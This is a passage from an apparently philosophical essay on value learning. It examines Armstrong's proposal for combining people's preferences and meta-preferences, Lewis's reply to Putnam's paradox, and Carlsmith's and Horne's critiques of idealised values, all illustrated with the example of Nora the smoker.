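Armstrong responds to the risk of wrong assumptions by looking for a method that can tolerate them. He wants an adequate result and doubts that an optimal one exists. He observes that people would find total poverty or a vicious dictatorship very bad even if it came with large compensating gains elsewhere. He therefore proposes combining some preferences with a smooth minimum, which gives a result close to the lowest score, so that a plan cannot score well by sacrificing one preference for the others.

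Suppose Nora cares about her health, her pleasures and her independence. Plan A scores 10, 10 and 0 on these, and plan B scores 6 on each. If we add the scores, A wins by 20 to 18, but if we double the weight of independence, B wins by 24 to 20. The result depends on a weight that the observer may easily get wrong. If we instead judge each plan by its lowest score (an ordinary minimum, for simplicity), B wins by 6 to 0, and it still wins whatever positive weights we give the three scores.

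This protects Nora against errors about how much she wants something, but not against errors about whether she wants it or its opposite. If the observer thinks she wants to be dependent on others, he will score plan B at −6 for independence. He will then choose plan A, which scores 0 because it gives her no independence.

Armstrong also expects compromise to be easier when resources are plentiful. Additional resources do less and less for most wants, so at some point helping a small neglected want takes fewer resources than further satisfying a large one. He makes an exception for wants that directly oppose each other, though he thinks even these are rarely exact opposites.

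These are good reasons to hope that many errors are survivable, but they apply to first-order preferences as much as to meta-preferences. Errors about meta-preferences may do more harm, because Armstrong lets strongly held meta-preferences change how his method combines everything else. In his plan, a person's disapproval can also reduce the weight of some preferences to zero. An observer who underestimates how much Nora enjoys her evenings will give her too few of them, but if he wrongly concludes that she disapproves of that enjoyment, he may give it no weight at all.

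### Agreement about what is irrational

People often agree about which of their friends' actions are mistakes. Armstrong suggests that evolution has given us similar ways of working out what others want, and that we also use them on ourselves. If Nora's friend judges that she would rather not smoke, Nora and her sister would probably reach roughly the same conclusion. An assumption that nearly everyone shares seems safer than one a programmer invents.

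Armstrong's example is a company that trains a program to detect clickbait, which he defines roughly as something people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The programmers collect examples, use them to find more candidates, label the clear cases, and adjust the program until its results look right. At each stage they rely on their own sense of what readers really want, so they are putting their own normative assumptions into the program, though they may think of this as debugging. Armstrong thinks this is fine where people's judgements agree, but expects programs built this way to do badly in unfamiliar situations, where the programmers' judgement is unreliable.

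However, the programmers could use this agreement without consulting anyone's meta-preferences. If almost everyone thinks that hearing a random number shouldn't change what one pays, the programmers can assume so directly. Agreement is a reason to prefer assumptions about meta-preferences only if people agree more about general standards than about particular cases. There is some evidence that they do, since most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed the ordinary rules of choice, though many then broke them. But more general standards leave more choices open. For example, two people who both want to be consistent may still disagree about which of their conflicting preferences to give up.

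In an online discussion of how to extend people's values to new situations, one participant compared moral views to train lines that share a stretch of track and then separate. Someone who travels only on the shared stretch never has to choose between them. As Steiner also noted, agreement on everyday cases need not extend to new ones.

Armstrong thinks the dispute about his theorem is partly a matter of emphasis. He says we can't infer what people want without a certain assumption, and his opponents answer that the assumption is obviously true. Both sides then use it. This is a fair description of ordinary life, where Nora's friend has no practical reason to doubt that Nora values her health. The disagreement matters more when different people find different assumptions obvious and someone has to choose between them.

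### Whose standards?

Even if Nora and a programmer were equally likely to be wrong about her habits, we might prefer to rely on her. It is her life, and she has less reason to complain that someone imposed his values on her if he acted on her own standard. This argument gives her meta-preferences a moral advantage over a stranger's opinion, even if they are no more accurate than other evidence, but not over her other wants, which are equally hers.

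The programmer's values still influence the result. He decides whether to ask about Nora's approvals or her enjoyment, which of her answers to count and how to combine them. In the same online discussion, the participant with the train lines argued that there is no neutral way to extend people's values, because the standards we use to judge a method are also preferences. The participant didn't think this was a serious problem, as long as designers admitted it. Another replied that a method can be fair without being neutral in this sense, as long as designers don't favour their own present values over other people's, or over the values people would develop as their moral understanding improved.

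This reply sets a reasonable limit on the designer's influence. If two programmers build different methods that lead to the same treatment of Nora, it hardly matters who built them. But if one method gives her a cigarette and the other a pill, someone has to choose between them, and calling both methods respectful of her wishes doesn't determine which one to use.

#### Ignorant but confident meta-preferences

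A critic of Armstrong's plan objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. The critic would worry less if Armstrong applied the plan to a philosopher such as William MacAskill, but thought most people might hold standards that would lead them badly astray. People's standards also differ and would lead them to different values, which can't all be right if there is one true morality. The critic concluded that avoiding a terrible outcome might require some paternalism about how people do philosophy, which Armstrong's plan lacked.

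Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give a person's preferences more weight than her meta-preferences. He also recognised the general problem of people who are ignorant but confident about what they ought to want, and said he was working on it.

Suppose a man's love for his daughter gives his wish to see her a weight of 4. He is also certain, on the basis of one pamphlet, that he ought not to care about relatives who reject his beliefs, as she does. If this conviction has a weight of 6 against seeing her, a machine that acts on these weights will help him cut her off. If the machine halves the conviction's weight because he is so badly informed, his wish to see her outweighs it by 4 to 3.

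Most of us would prefer the second result, but the man's own standards didn't produce it. Somebody decided that he was ignorant and that his ignorance should halve the weight. Armstrong's answer therefore gives up part of the advantage of relying on a person's own standards to protect against the worst of them. A further preference of the man's, such as a wish to be well informed, might justify the discount, but he may not have one, and if he does, it raises the same problem one level up.

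The critic then asked how the plan would treat someone who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. To follow that meta-preference, a machine would have to learn how to do philosophy well, and nobody knows how to teach it that. Armstrong suggested simulating the person until that person thought he had found a good method, or searching for a description of a method the person would accept. Armstrong expected that his own plan would more likely produce something the person could see the point of but would find partly arbitrary.

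They also disagreed about how far to commit to a theory of ethics in advance. The critic didn't want any plan to assume that there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. Armstrong said he would defer to a theory of such facts if someone had compelling reasons for it, but thought this very unlikely. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* defends the more cautious position. It concludes that we should be uncertain for now, because the arguments for every proposed account of the nature of values are flawed or inconclusive. This counts as much against permanently fixing one assumption about meta-preferences as against permanently fixing many about preferences, but someone who has made many separate assumptions may find it easier to correct one without starting again.

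### Evidence or a rule

So far, Nora's meta-preferences have mostly served as evidence, which the reversed reading explains as well as the sensible one. Her friend could also treat them as a rule that limits which readings he may adopt. This might work where more evidence fails, because he would have to follow the rule rather than explain it.

Philosophers of language have discussed a similar distinction. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, examines an argument that Hilary Putnam made in *Models and Reality* (1980) and other works. Putnam asked what connects our words to the things they refer to. If the only requirement is that our whole theory of the world comes out true, then almost any world with enough things in it will do, as long as the theory is consistent. We can always match words to things in some way that makes the theory true.

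For example, suppose Nana is a cat and Elmo is a tree. If we reinterpret "Nana" to refer to the tree, "Elmo" to refer to the cat, "is a cat" to apply to trees and "is a tree" to apply to cats, then "Nana is a cat" and "Elmo is a tree" are still true. The natural objection is that a name refers to whatever causes people to use it, and the cat causes people to say "Nana". But if we add "Nana causes people to say 'Nana'" to our theory, we can reinterpret "causes" as some other relation that holds between the tree and people's uses of "Nana". Putnam replies to every proposed constraint in this way, arguing that stating it just gives us more theory to interpret. As the University of Manchester (2017) summarises the dispute, no number of added descriptions can rule out the odd interpretations.

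Lewis answers that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. An interpretation "must conform to C itself", where C is the constraint, and not just make our statement of C true. If C is that names refer to their causes, then "Nana" has to refer to the cat, because the cat is what really causes people to use the name. An interpretation that makes the sentence about causes true by changing the meaning of "causes" breaks the constraint.

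Lewis admits that this answer won't win an argument with a determined sceptic, who can always ask what the words in the answer refer to. But he thinks someone can be right about what makes reference possible without being able to win that argument. Similarly, Nora's friend may be right about her even though he can't refute every rival reading, since Theorem 1 shows only that her behaviour can't prove him right.

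#### Carrying the answer over to Nora

Lewis was writing about words, so applying his argument to meta-preferences is an analogy. The reversed reading says that Nora approves of valuing illness, so it gets round the linking assumption much as Putnam's reinterpretation gets round the constraint on names. Following Lewis, Nora's friend could reply that Nora's reward has to match her real approvals, not whatever approvals a reading assigns to her.

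If he also takes her at her word about what those approvals are, the reversed reading fails, because the rule forbids him to explain her remarks with a strange meta-planner. In the same way, the two assumptions together left only two of the 16 readings in the smoker example.

The analogy weakens here because Lewis and Nora's friend have different aims. Lewis wants to explain how words can have definite referents, and for that a suitable constraint only has to exist, even if nobody can discover it. Nora's friend has to apply the constraint. If Nora's real approvals are the opposite of what she says, a rule to match them requires him to treat her as someone who values illness. He needs the sincerity assumption to know what the rule requires.

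He could avoid this by following her stated wishes instead of her real approvals. He could obey that rule even if he had no idea whether she meant what she said, but he would still have to decide whether her words call for a pill, a refusal or only sympathy. And if the reversed reading were true, he would be following the rule perfectly while working against everything she wanted, so the rule would determine his behaviour without reducing the greatest regret he might cause.

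He also has to choose to obey the rule. He could just as consistently follow the opposite rule and always do the reverse of what Nora says she approves of. If his only reason for following the first rule is that she says she wants him to, he is relying on one more remark, which he has to interpret like the others. Lewis makes a related point about language. He argues that if constraints on reference held only because we stipulated them, Putnam would be right, since the stipulation would be just more theory. Lewis therefore looks for a constraint in the world itself.

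He finds it in some classes of things being more natural than others. The class of silver things has a unity that a class containing a sparrow, a shoe and some coffee lacks. He proposes that words refer to natural classes where possible, with naturalness weighed against making our theory true. It is hard to find a similar way to exclude the reversed reading. A want for illness divides the world in the same place as a want for health, so neither is obviously more natural.

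The difference between happiness and misery might help, as a commenter on one of Armstrong's posts suggested. The commenter imagined a chess program that seeks the lowest score after someone has reversed the sign of every score. If it runs on a machine that also represents positive and negative numbers the wrong way round, the same wires light up as in the ordinary program on an ordinary machine. The commenter concluded that the programs differ only in how we describe them, but thought that happiness and misery are really different and that people avoid misery because it is bad. Armstrong replied that the example shows why we have to work out what a mind's symbols stand for, and that ascribing a preference to someone is still an interpretation.

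If the commenter is right, we have a reason, independent of anything Nora says, to reject readings on which she aims at her own misery. That would be better than relying on her sincerity alone. But it wouldn't show whether her approvals should outrank her enjoyment, since she really does both enjoy smoking and regret it.

Treating meta-preferences as a rule is limited progress. Nora's friend no longer has to prove that she means what she says before he can act on it, much as a doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment without a theory of the patient's mind. He has replaced an assumption about Nora with a decision about how to treat her, and he can defend that decision on moral grounds that no record of her behaviour could provide.

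### Which Nora should decide?

A rule to follow Nora's approvals has to specify which approvals count, such as those she would give if she were calm, or if she knew all the relevant facts. Philosophers call this idealisation. On one popular view, something is valuable for a person because she would value it after suitable idealisation. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) finds this view attractive, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values. But he argues that it can't supply an authoritative standard.

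His main difficulty is deciding which process is suitable. Brainwashing would also change what Nora values, so we must rule some processes out. If she were a robot whose goals somebody had written into one component, we could add to her knowledge and keep the goals fixed, but then we could read the goals and wouldn't need to idealise her. People have no such component. On this view, the process determines their values, so we can't use those values to check whether it has gone wrong.

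Carlsmith gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. She would now say that the novel brainwashes people, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Whether her idealised self should read it depends on which description is correct, but we were supposed to settle that by appealing to her idealised self.

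Some process might be best regardless of what the person thinks. Carlsmith considers full information the most promising candidate, since it prevents mistakes such as caring for the happiness of a puppy that is really a simple robot. But the order in which someone learns things may affect what she ends up valuing, and even full information doesn't determine how she should balance a simple principle against a strong intuition. A mind that knew everything might also be so unlike hers that she had no reason to trust it. Carlsmith imagines an enormously enlarged version of himself who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors computing something he can't understand, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake.

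Another option is to use the process that the person herself favours. This comes closest to relying on her meta-preferences, but she may favour several processes. It would also put her views about the process beyond criticism, although she could reasonably reject a method of reflection after discovering that it would make her give up something she cherishes. Carlsmith asks, as Watson asked Frankfurt, why a desire should win merely because it is about another desire. For example, someone who wants a colleague to suffer, and wishes she didn't want this, has two conflicting desires.

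If we instead use the process she would favour after idealisation, our reasoning is circular. We could avoid the circularity by accepting any process that approves of itself, but this test is too easy to pass. Someone could be brainwashed into loving paperclips and also into regarding the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values partly by choosing them, and can treat their idealised selves as advisers they are free to ignore. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could just reject that self. If Carlsmith is right, Nora may not yet have settled some of the standards an observer hopes to consult. An observer who fixed the process of reflection in advance would make part of that choice for her.

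One reply is to tolerate some uncertainty about the process. Carlsmith acknowledges that most of his possible idealised selves would probably agree that he shouldn't torture cats or spend his life eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. This supports Armstrong's hope that many reasonable methods will avoid disaster. It helps less with cigarettes, because Nora's possible selves might well disagree about them.

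One reader of the essay considered the argument that people should defer to reflection because all good processes of reflection might agree, and people lose nothing by deferring if the processes disagree. The reader thought this made sense only for people who are unsure of their values, because someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for. Another reader was less troubled by arbitrary choices, because people's instincts and desires are already arbitrary and they have nothing else to start from.

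Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, also argues that idealisation produces too many ideal selves. His example is a woman who wants health, good relationships, an interesting life and, above all, to protect the environment. One ideal version of her is a marine biologist, another a conservationist and a third an eco-terrorist. He rejects the suggestion that she should follow whichever is most like her present self, because people idealise to correct their present mistakes.

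Horne then considers letting the ideal selves vote. Suppose 40 of 100 vote for eco-terrorism, 35 for conservation and 25 for marine biology. Eco-terrorism wins if each self has one vote, even if the other 60 all consider it the worst option. Ranked voting could avoid this result, but Horne still doubts that the outcome would be closely enough connected to what the actual woman wants. He ends by leaving her free to choose which ideal self has authority, though he recognises the worry that this "just moves the arbitrariness bump in the rug".

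If Nora had the same freedom, she might choose to be someone who has given up cigarettes, or someone who smokes after dinner without regret. Her friend could respect either choice, but he would have to infer it from what she said or did, and assume that she had chosen what she seemed to choose.
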